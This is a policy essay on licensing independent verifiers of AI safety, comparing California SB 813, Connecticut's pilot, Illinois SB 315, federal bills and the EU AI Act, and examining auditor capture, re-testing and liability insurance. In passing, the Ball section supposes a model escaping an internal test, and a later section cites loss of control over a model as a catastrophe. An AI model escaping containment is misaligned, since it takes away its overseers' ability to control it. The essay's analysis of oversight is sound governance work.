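Some of this legislation grew out of *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), which argues for a "nomocratic" structure. This is the economist Friedrich Hayek's word for an order built around a process instead of a goal. Ball compares it to the American Constitution, which lays down how to solve problems and settle disputes without saying what the country should achieve. He thinks AI could cause too wide a range of problems for anyone to plan around a fixed list.

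Under his proposal, a government commission licenses private bodies. Each body publishes technical standards for safety and security, and checks once a year that the developers it certifies meet them. Developers choose whether to seek certification. If they are certified, nobody can sue them in tort (the law that lets injured people claim compensation) when a user misuses their model and harms someone. The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also doesn't cover the developer's own use of a model, such as an internal test from which the model escapes.

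Ball defends this shield by arguing that American law already treats other basic technologies similarly. For example, victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also worries that without the shield, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order the lawsuits arrived.

The proposal roughly identifies the harms to address. Ball wants the private bodies to concentrate on physical injury and property loss, because the shield covers those harms. The private bodies choose the measures and thresholds, and the only general requirement is that developers meet a heightened standard of care. The commission would review an applicant's technical ability but would have no broad power to write rules.

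The commission could revoke a private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a client's breaches. All of that body's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits, which Ball hopes will discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. Suppose there are two private bodies with three clients each, and one body overlooks a client's broken safeguards, which later lead to a disaster. Revocation would expose all three of its clients to lawsuits, including two that had done nothing wrong. That risk would have given those two a good reason to choose a stricter body. But the commission would have to justify removing protection from half the industry without being able to point to an agreed target that the private body had missed.

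Ball expects targets to come later, once there is more data on how people use AI and what goes wrong. Lawmakers could then judge private bodies by, for example, the number of incidents in which their clients' models caused injury or damage. This order is sensible because no one knows much about how often such incidents happen now.

However, the shield could slow the collection of that data, because lawsuits are one way the cause and cost of an accident enter the public record. Ball encounters this problem when he considers limiting the shield to incidents that cause less than $500 million of damage. He notes that damages are hard to estimate without litigation, which his proposal is meant to avoid, and suggests that the law name a neutral third party to estimate them. A legislature that adopted his plan would also need to require developers to report incidents, or the targets might never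 be set.

### Three versions of SB 813

Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom also sponsored California's SB 813. The bill's first version was close to Ball's plan, and developers could gain protection from tort liability by meeting the standards of a private organisation that the state attorney general had accredited.

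By June 2026 the bill looked very different. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an official analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a state commission with seven members. They included representatives of large and small AI businesses, an academic, somebody to speak for workers, and the attorney general. The commission would have published two kinds of standard:

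- A minimum compliance standard would determine whether an AI system met the requirements of state law.
- An advanced safety standard would determine whether a system "substantially exceeds" that minimum, follows emerging best practices and "achieves demonstrable outcomes" for safety.

The minimum standard would have added little for the most advanced models. California's main law for these models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so checking legal compliance largely means checking whether a developer followed its own plan.

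The advanced standard was the closest California came to a government objective. An IVO would have needed the ability to verify that a system's level of risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, its likely misuses, the people it affected, and how severe and likely the harms were. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "reasonably low", but a public body would have had to make it more specific, with a review at least once a year, and every IVO would have worked from the same published standards.

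The commission and both standards were then removed from the bill. The state Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 37 votes to none on 30 August, and the governor signed the bill on 9 September, although AI Frontiers had reported that it had failed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the work to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, which has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria for IVOs.

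An applicant must describe its qualifications and the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. The agency then considers whether the applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, has skilled staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays independent of the companies it assesses. The final law changed the definition of an IVO from an auditor with expertise in judging whether systems achieved demonstrable outcomes, as in the June version, to one with expertise in assessing risks and identifying the metrics used in the assessment.

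Suppose two organisations apply to assess how much a model could help with cyberattacks. One proposes to count how many of 1,000 dangerous requests the model refuses. The other proposes to record how long a skilled team takes to get past the safeguards. If both are competent and independent, the agency can designate both. The law requires them to propose metrics but doesn't require them to state a pass mark. A customer comparing the safety of two developers' models could find that the two organisations had measured different things.

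The scheme is also voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. Developers can operate in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. The bill takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The liability shield is now only a rule of evidence. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor checked the system according to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording refers to the fact of the audit, not its result, which is odd because a jury would surely care more about what the auditor found. Still, a developer can show the jury a good report, and an injured person keeps the right to sue.

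The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These have to take account of six kinds of failing:

- not following appropriate standards
- misrepresenting something important in an application, audit report or disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
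- lapses in cybersecurity

An IVO could avoid all six even if the systems it assessed caused great harm. A disaster might cast doubt on the IVO's competence, but the agency would have to argue this from the quality of the IVO's work.

The law doesn't explicitly limit the agency to these grounds, so the agency could probably add one based on outcomes before the 2028 deadline. It would need better information to apply that ground. Each IVO must file an annual report that summarises its methods and describes changes to its funding, governance and application. The report doesn't have to include how many systems the IVO assessed, how many it found unsafe or how many later hurt someone.

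A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The state will be able to use the register to see who is selling audits, but not whether the audits make anyone safer.

### Connecticut asks applicants for a number

Connecticut's pilot requires much more of applicants. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs between July 2027 and June 2030. This part of the act has since been replaced by provisions that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes as "substantially similar" in its summary of a later bill, HB 5222, so details may have changed a little.

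Under the original text, an applicant must list the risks it will verify models against. For each risk, it must propose:

1. a definition of the acceptable level of risk
2. metrics that can show whether that level produces good outcomes
3. a target for each metric, with the data behind it
4. a way of checking whether verified models keep meeting the targets

For example, an applicant that wants to verify that customer-service chatbots don't leak personal data might propose counting how often a chatbot reveals one customer's details to another. It might set a hypothetical target of no more than one leak a year for every million customers, based on how often human staff make the same mistake. The application would then specify the harm, the measure, the threshold and the evidence, which is more than SB 813 requires.

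In the pilot, the applicant proposes the safety standards and the department decides whether to accept them. A rival applicant could propose a limit of 50 leaks per million customers and give itself far more room for error. Fathom, which welcomed the law, therefore overstates the state's role when it describes the pilot as a check on whether AI products meet safety standards "set by the state". Kalkar and colleagues describe it similarly.

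The department does have some bargaining power, because it can reject the rival and must sign a memorandum with each IVO. The memorandum defines the harms to prevent and sets minimum standards for verification and auditing. The act's list of required contents doesn't mention the numerical targets, but leaving them out would be a mistake.

Connecticut is also the only one of these states to let officials act against a verifier because of harm caused by a model it verified. The department's commissioner may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if the harm is of the type that its programme was supposed to prevent and reflects "a material deficiency" in the programme's methods, standards or verification process.

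Suppose a verified chatbot gives a stranger a customer's home address. If the IVO never tested whether the chatbot kept customers' records apart, the commissioner has a strong case against the IVO. If the company connected a new database after the check and told nobody, the IVO probably keeps its approval. Separating a verifier's failings from its client's in this way is fairer than holding the IVO responsible for everything its clients do.

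It also gives the commissioner a harder job than counting leaks, because somebody in the department has to understand the tests well enough to say which one was missing and whether a competent verifier would have included it. An official could probably learn to do this for chatbots and customer records. But if a model had helped someone make a pathogen, the department would need the kind of expertise that governments hire private regulators to provide.

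Missing the target isn't a separate reason for revocation, but the commissioner can act if an IVO's verification process is "ineffective or misleading", or if the IVO's continued participation would not be in the public interest. Persistently missing the target would be good evidence that the process was ineffective, especially since the IVO chose the target itself.

Developers get a narrower benefit in court than they do in California. They can use their verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only if the case concerns a risk that the verification covered. They can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction that the IVO required. The pilot covers harms to data privacy, but the benefit mostly doesn't apply to them.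 The chatbot company in the example would probably gain little, because a leaked address is not in itself a personal injury or damage to property.

The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, at most eighteen months after it opens, and may consider whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm. Eighteen months should be long enough to count data leaks at a few companies, but it is far too short to learn anything about rare disasters.

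### Audits of the developer's own plan

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside verification of developers. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, goes beyond the earlier laws in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

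Illinois's frontier AI law defines the harm but lets developers choose how to measure the risk and how much of it is acceptable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of California's SB 53, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the developer's main duty, which is to write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to update it each year.

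The audit can therefore show whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether it promised enough, which is the usual weakness of a management standard.

Illinois also has much less control over its auditors than Connecticut has over its IVOs. Kalkar and colleagues found no designated licensing authority in the law, only a requirement that auditors be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies they audit. Because the state doesn't license auditors, it has no licence to revoke when one approves a careless developer. The law does usefully require developers to report critical safety incidents. If the reports are good enough, they could supply the data that Ball wants collected before anybody sets targets.

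The bills in Congress would make audits compulsory and require auditors to hold a federal licence. One is a discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Kalkar and colleagues, IVOs would audit frontier developers twice a year for catastrophic risk under the draft. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, would license the IVOs, and nobody could sue an IVO over its work except for wilful misconduct.

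This immunity would remove one of the few ways a verifier could be penalized for bad outcomes. If an IVO carelessly approves a dangerous model, a lawsuit from the victims is a slow, crude test of its work, but it doesn't require the government to have set a target beforehand. With the immunity, the licensing office would be almost the only check on a verifier that was merely careless.

The FRONTIER AI Act succeeded the draft in July. It would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce, to verify that they were reducing catastrophic risks. AI Frontiers describes the IVOs as auditing developers' "risk-management efforts", which doesn't specify how much remaining risk is tolerable.

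The bill could still lead to a common measure, because CAISI would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards. The government would supply most of an objective if these included pass marks, but if they only explained how to run an evaluation, each developer or IVO would still decide what counted as a good result.

Anthropic, which the federal bills would cover, proposed in its June 2026 policy framework that an independent evaluator review a developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with the report's main claims, including the overall level of risk. The California committee quoted the framework at length. This proposal goes further than auditing paperwork because the evaluator would have to judge how dangerous the model is, but no one could act on that judgment without a risk threshold.

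Kalkar and colleagues report that under a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model. A catastrophe would mean at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The bill specifies how large the catastrophe must be, but describes its probability only with the word "imminent". An evaluator who believed that a model had a 1 in 50 chance of causing such a catastrophe within five years might well decide that this wasn't imminent, even though most people would want someone to act on it.

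### The European division of labour

The European Union writes requirements in general terms and asks official standards bodies to turn them into technical detail, rather than expecting each verifier to bring its own metrics. It has done this for many products since the 1980s.

EU toy safety law is an example of this working well. The legislature chooses which harm to prevent, and a standards body decides how to measure it and where to set the threshold. The law requires that a toy must not be a dangerous flammable object in a child's surroundings. A harmonised European standard, EN 71-2, limits how fast a flame may spread across a soft toy to 30 millimetres a second. Because the standard is harmonised, officials presume that a toymaker who follows it has met the legal requirement, though a toymaker can also prove that its toy is safe in some other way.

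The EU's AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The harmonised standards are supposed to specify what these words require.

In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for the EU AI Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, so it mostly describes how a company should organise its work. By the end of 2025 the EU had not recognised any harmonised standards under the Act.

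Even finished standards may contain few numerical limits. A single limit on how fast flames can spread works for soft toys because they all burn in much the same way. But an acceptable error rate for a hiring tool depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer hired before.

The Act also has companies, rather than outside verifiers, assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists, including hiring. Where the law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, a national authority designates it based on its competence, independence and procedures. The authority can withdraw the designation if the body stops meeting those conditions or neglects its duties. California will look at much the same things. For now, a voluntary Code of Practice covers the most advanced general-purpose models, and it lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

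The European method would eventually give every company the same standard. California's method allows verification to start sooner, but it lets each IVO decide what to measure. Connecticut's pilot is a reasonable way to test the competing proposals, as long as the state eventually chooses among them.

### Who fills in each part

The table shows who supplies each part of the objective. It includes Ohio's HB 628, a December 2025 bill that Kalkar and colleagues also summarise. The bill would let the state attorney general license IVOs that are independent and have rigorous methods for assessing whichever risks they choose.

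| Scheme | Harm | Measure | Threshold | Evidence | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Injury and loss of property | Private body decides | Private body decides, within a "heightened standard of care" | Yearly audits | Developers that opt in |
| California SB 813 (law) | IVO decides | IVO proposes | None required | Whatever methods the IVO proposes | IVOs; no developer has to hire one |
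| Connecticut pilot (law) | IVO proposes, state agrees | IVO proposes | IVO proposes | IVO's protocol, with data shared with the state | Up to five IVOs and developers that volunteer |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Catastrophic risk, defined by statute | Developer's framework | Developer's framework | Yearly independent audit | Large frontier developers |
| Ohio HB 628 (bill) | IVO decides | IVO decides | None given | Methods the state finds rigorous enough | IVOs that want a licence |
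| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Catastrophic risk | CAISI to develop evaluation standards | None given | Assessment every six months | The largest frontier developers |
| EU AI Act (law) | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Standards bodies | "Acceptable" risk, for standards bodies and companies to interpret | Mostly the company's own assessment | Companies that supply high-risk systems |

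Most schemes that name a harm in law are mandatory for developers, perhaps because legislators find it hard to require an audit without saying what it is for. In the voluntary American schemes, the IVO can choose what to check.

None of these schemes makes a verifier's licence depend on keeping an outcome within a limit set by the government, as a regulatory market requires. Connecticut's comes closest, because harm from a verified model can count against the IVO and the IVO must commit to a number. Under Ball's proposal, a disaster could prompt an investigation, but the commission would still have to find negligence. Kalkar and colleagues mention two grounds for revoking a licence under Ohio's bill, lost independence and obsolete methods, and neither is a measure of harm.

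Connecticut could turn its pilot into a real outcome test with a fairly small change. The department would choose one target for each type of risk and apply it to every IVO that covers that risk. A clear failure to meet the target would be a reason for revocation unless the IVO could show that it wasn't to blame.

Leak counts could justify this for the chatbots. Suppose the department sets the target at one leak a year per million customers, and an IVO's clients have two million customers in total. If the clients were exactly on target, they would have about two leaks a year. The chance of their having nine or more, each with a separate cause, would be about 1 in 4,000, so an IVO whose clients had nine couldn't plausibly blame bad luck. It could still argue that its clients had ignored its instructions, but it would have to produce the records to prove it.

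The same clause would help very little with the catastrophic risks in the Illinois law and the federal bill, because such disasters are too rare to count this way.

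## What happens to an objective when verifiers compete for clients

Connecticut could set one data-leak target for every IVO, but each developer would still choose which IVO checked its leaks. AI Frontiers objects that under the main American schemes, including SB 813, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports the same worry from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind both of the state's new laws on AI auditors.

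Hadfield and Clark's claim that private regulators don't compete on quality holds only if the government notices whenever a regulator falls short. Economists have described two ways of falling short that are easy to miss, even when the contract specifies exact numbers.

### Cutting what the contract doesn't cover

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private company to do it. Its main example is prisons. A contract can specify the number of guards, but not how well they will handle a fight. A company that hires cheaper, less experienced guards keeps the savings, even though this exposes prisoners to more violence.

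In their model, a manager can find ways to save money, but each saving also lowers quality. Society gains only if the saving is worth more than the lost quality. A private contractor keeps the saving and bears none of the loss, so it cuts costs too far. A public manager cuts less because he needs the government's approval and gets only part of the benefit. For the same reasons, he is also less likely to come up with improvements.

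Suppose a private regulator must spend 500 hours testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. Experienced testers cost £400 an hour and beginners cost £100, so using beginners saves £150,000. Half of all models have a serious weakness. Experienced testers find it 80 percent of the time and beginners 40 percent, and each missed weakness leads to £2 million of damage. Using beginners therefore adds:

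0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) × £2 million = £400,000 of expected damage

The regulator gains £150,000, everyone else loses £400,000, and the records show exactly 500 hours of testing. (All the figures are invented.)

Competition makes this worse, because a rival that uses beginners can charge less. Hart and colleagues thought competition could help where customers can judge quality and leave, as parents can move a child out of a bad school. But a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to switch regulators because its current one finds too few weaknesses.

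If the government required every tester to have five years' experience, a private regulator could still save money by cutting computing power or the time testers get to follow up a suspicious result.

### Moving effort to whatever the government counts

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. For example, if a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

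Suppose a private regulator has 1,000 staff hours to divide between improving its clients' scores on a fixed bank of dangerous questions, which the government measures, and searching for new kinds of attack, which the government can't measure. For each task, the harm prevented is £100,000 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour prevents less harm than the one before.

| Hours on the question bank | Hours on new attacks | Harm prevented |
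|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | £4.5 million |
| 800 | 200 | £4.2 million |
| 1,000 | 0 | £3.2 million |

If the licence depends only on the question bank, the regulator has a reason to choose the bottom row. If it does, the public loses £1.3 million of protection, even when the score is perfectly accurate and the pass mark is sensible. A more accurate score could strengthen the temptation, because hours spent on improving the score would raise it more reliably.

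Holmström and Milgrom found that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward the one task it can measure. The employer can also divide the tasks among different people. A government could leave the question bank to private regulators and pay a separate team a fixed salary to look for new attacks, though it would have to trust that team to work hard.

### Exact limits and false readings in Gujarat

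A verifier can also measure the right thing and lie about the result. The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor check their emissions every year. The limit for particulates, the fine dust from smokestacks, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. This objective was very precise, but the factories chose and paid their auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly selected 233 for the new system, which had four parts:

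- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the particulate limit. When engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

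Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the system and not from dishonest firms being drawn to the old one.

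The treated factories got all four parts at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does show that a precise limit isn't enough when the verifier's next contract depends on the company it is checking.

### Lenient garages and generous ratings

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analyses 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages in New York State to see what happens as the number of competing garages grows. Drivers chose where to have their cars tested, and the state restricted what garages could charge.

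Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car, which gave them a good reason to be lenient. New garages seem to have used leniency to win their first customers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, since garages don't open in random places, but we would expect this pattern if drivers look for garages that will pass their cars.

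Hadfield and Clark want many private regulators and easy switching, so that revoking a licence is a realistic threat. But the garages were most lenient under those same conditions. A cap on fees might not help, because regulators that can't offer a lower price may offer an easier test.

A garage can afford to lose one driver, but a private regulator with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many of today's AI assessors are small and vulnerable to this kind of dependence.

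Credit rating agencies had large clients too. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank that couldn't get the top AAA rating from one agency would go to a more compliant one. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

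Scholl argues that the agencies had no reason to behave differently. Refusing a rating lost them business at once, while the penalties came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. A private regulator could make the same calculation. Suppose its licence is worth £40 million in future profits, and an honest report would cost it a client worth £2 million. Going easy on that client pays unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by more than:

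£2 million ÷ £40 million = 5 percentage points

A licensing office that needs decades of records to tell a bad regulator from an unlucky one will struggle to create that much risk. It may also hesitate to impose the penalty. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

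Hadfield and Clark also treat the rating agencies as a warning, but they blame a lack of oversight and the agencies' protection from liability. Those causes explain much of what went wrong with ratings, but not what happened in Gujarat, where the auditors had an official limit, a regulator to report to and a legal duty to tell the truth.

### When paying for detection backfires

If clients reward leniency, the government could pay private regulators to be strict. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how different payments would work. The model has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, which copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

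The companies race to build a new AI system. In the main example, a company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe company but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If a regulator catches the company skipping safety work, it has to slow to half the speed of a safe company.

Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, which costs 1 unit per client. A good regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, and a lazy one never does. Because companies see their regulator's choice before deciding how to behave, many learn to be safe under a good regulator and unsafe under a lazy one.

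The government can pay 1.2 units per client. This is what a regulator earns when its clients behave in that way:

| Payment rule | Good regulator | Lazy regulator |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −1 | 0 |
| Pay every regulator | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Pay for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Pay unless the regulator missed an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying every regulator changes nothing, because the lazy ones still earn 1 unit more. A bounty for each unsafe company caught also fails, because a good regulator deters its clients from behaving unsafely and so earns no bounty. Regulators learn to stop investing, and the companies go back to being unsafe.

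Only the last rule makes good testing profitable. Bova and colleagues call it a vigilant incentive, because the government has to watch for unsafe companies that the regulator missed and take the money back.

The model assumes that the government always catches lazy regulators. If it catches only one in ten, a lazy regulator keeps its payment nine times in ten and earns 1.08 units on average, much more than the good regulator's 0.2. To make good testing more profitable again, the government would have to raise the payment from 1.2 units to more than 10.

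Even with perfect monitoring, the simulated market doesn't always stay safe. If companies drift into acting safely whatever their regulator does, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 again. Regulators then cut their testing, and some companies return to taking risks. In the same model, a government regulator with equally good detection prevents more unsafe behaviour but also slows companies down where the risk is too low to justify it. Bova and colleagues count avoiding that slowdown as an advantage of regulatory markets, though they accept that it matters less if a disaster would do a lot of harm to outsiders.

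The model matches companies with regulators, so it leaves out companies shopping for a lenient one, but Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that evaluate them favourably. If leniency earned a regulator 2 extra units in fees, the gap between good and lazy regulators would grow from 1 unit to 3, and the payment would have to exceed 3. The model also assumes that the government can establish whether an AI system is unsafe, which is the hardest part for a general-purpose system.

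### Taking the choice away from the client

The proposed remedies differ in how much the government still has to specify.

| Remedy | What it changes | What the government must still specify |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund with assigned verifiers | Who chooses and pays the verifier | What competent testing looks like |
| Government re-testing | The chance of exposing a false report | A repeatable test, and how big a discrepancy counts against the verifier |
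| Mandatory liability insurance | Who loses money after an accident | Which harms count, who is liable and how much cover to buy |

Kalkar and colleagues propose a version of Gujarat's first two changes. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting an evaluation plan, and a committee would first check their expertise and then compare costs among the qualified bids. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement.

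The fund would pay as the IVO reached agreed milestones. It would pay nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, which avoids the bounty problem in Bova's model.

Governments already make companies in other industries pay for reviews. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the official review of their products, and Britain's financial regulator can appoint a reviewer and make the company under review pay. A voluntary fund would be more fragile. Meta put $130 million in an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

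A pooled fund doesn't need outcomes defined as precisely as a licence test does, because a committee can reject an incompetent plan without knowing how many cyberattacks are tolerable. But the IVO is paid if it uses certified evaluators and follows its plan, so it can still spend less on anything the plan doesn't mention. Kalkar and colleagues say its findings should be "evidence, not verdicts", which leaves regulators and courts to decide what counts as a pass.

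The fund would also end the developer's right to choose its IVO, a central feature of a regulatory market. IVOs would still compete, but for the committee's approval. That seems a good trade to me, because the committee has no model to release and so has less reason than a developer to favor a lenient IVO.

### Repeating the verifier's tests

Re-testing is compatible with a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could audit random samples of transactions from the banks that each private regulator oversees, or test a regulator's procedures by attacking drones. Kalkar and colleagues propose that officials review randomly chosen evaluations, the most consequential ones, and any that attract credible complaints. An IVO with unsupported conclusions would have to do more testing at its own expense.

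In Gujarat, re-testing worked because a second engineer could measure the same smokestack. Scores on AI tests vary much more between teams. Suppose a private regulator understates the danger of its clients' models by 8 points on a 100-point scale, and honest scores vary between tests with a standard deviation of 10 points. The gap between a report and a re-test then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so a gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

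The licensing office would need at least a dozen re-tests before the average gap was convincing, which would take at least two years if the regulator's clients release six models a year. If honest scores varied by only 2 points, a single re-test could be enough. A more reliable test means the government pays for fewer re-tests, and it makes it harder for a dishonest verifier to blame the gap on noise.

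### Putting a price on harm

Mandatory liability insurance would let the government avoid stating a safety level. Developers would have to buy cover for the damage their models cause, and AI Frontiers argues that insurers would then be risking their own money on their assessments. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claim, while a verifier that makes the same mistake may lose some reputation years later.

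Suppose one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 100 chance. Ignoring overheads, fair annual premiums would be $1 million and $10 million. If a safeguard costs $5 million a year and would bring the second developer's risk down to the first's, it would save $9 million in premiums, so the developer has good reason to buy it without anyone in government deciding whether 1 in 100 is acceptable. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment from the Institute for Law and AI on a Californian policy report, makes this case for liability in general. Liability rises automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which often know the cheapest ones.

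Insurers can also have a stronger reason to prevent harm than their customers do. LawAI gives the example of fireproofing a house. If it costs £1,000 and saves the owner £600 and the neighbours £900, the owner won't pay for it, but an insurer that covers the whole street might. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could profit from safety research that helped them all.

An insurer would probably hire verifiers as well. It would be a much better client than the developer, because it loses money if the verifier is too lenient.

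This approach removes the threshold from the objective but still needs the other four parts: the law must specify which harms count, how courts should measure them, what evidence links them to a model, and who pays. Existing American law is poorly suited to this. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, developers are generally liable only if they neglected a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. AI safety has few such precautions, so insurers would not have to pay for many harms, and compulsory insurance would do little without stricter liability.

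### Losses too large to insure

Insurance works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. The disasters that worry governments most are neither.

Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and its assets and insurance total $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would save society $500 million a year on average, but would save the developer and its insurer only $25 million, because neither can lose more than it has. They would rationally decide not to buy the safeguard. If the disaster killed most of the people who could sue, the price of insurance would reflect even less of the harm.

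Insurers are already nervous about much smaller losses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says the main problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS says it never developed the verification that would have let insurers control risk as well as price it.

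Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would supply the missing information. If so, insurance can't simply replace verification, because insurers need verification results before they can set a price.

Insurers also compete for clients. If the fair annual premium for a 1 in 100 chance each year of a $1 billion loss is $10 million, an insurer that charges $2 million will win the business, and it has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. Its managers may have collected their bonuses and left before the disaster. A single flaw in a widely used model could also produce claims from many customers at once, which makes bankruptcy more likely. To prevent this, the government would have to make insurers hold enough capital, and it would need an estimate of the risk to know how much is enough.

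Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure losses that private companies may not cover. Developers above a certain size would pay a fee for every training run, and some of the money would fund safety research. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods, because officials can estimate it more easily than the chance of a disaster. But if the fee depended only on compute, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay as much as a careless rival, so the fee would give developers no reason to improve their safeguards.

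Another option is to make AI companies share liability for one another's catastrophes, as Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes. They might then insure each other, as many large American law firms do, and would have a reason to watch each other closely, which they are better qualified to do than almost any outsider. They would still run out of money in a large enough disaster, and they might also prefer to agree on a lenient view of what caused their shared losses.

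Investors could provide more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests as a possible licence condition. Investors would pay into a separate fund and receive regular interest from the developer. If a defined disaster occurred, the fund would pay out and the investors would lose their money. Because the fund holds the money from the start, payment wouldn't depend on an insurer staying solvent. But investors won't buy a bond that pays out after a loosely defined "serious" incident, so the contract would need to state how many deaths or how much damage triggers a payment, over what period, and how to prove that the developer's model was responsible.
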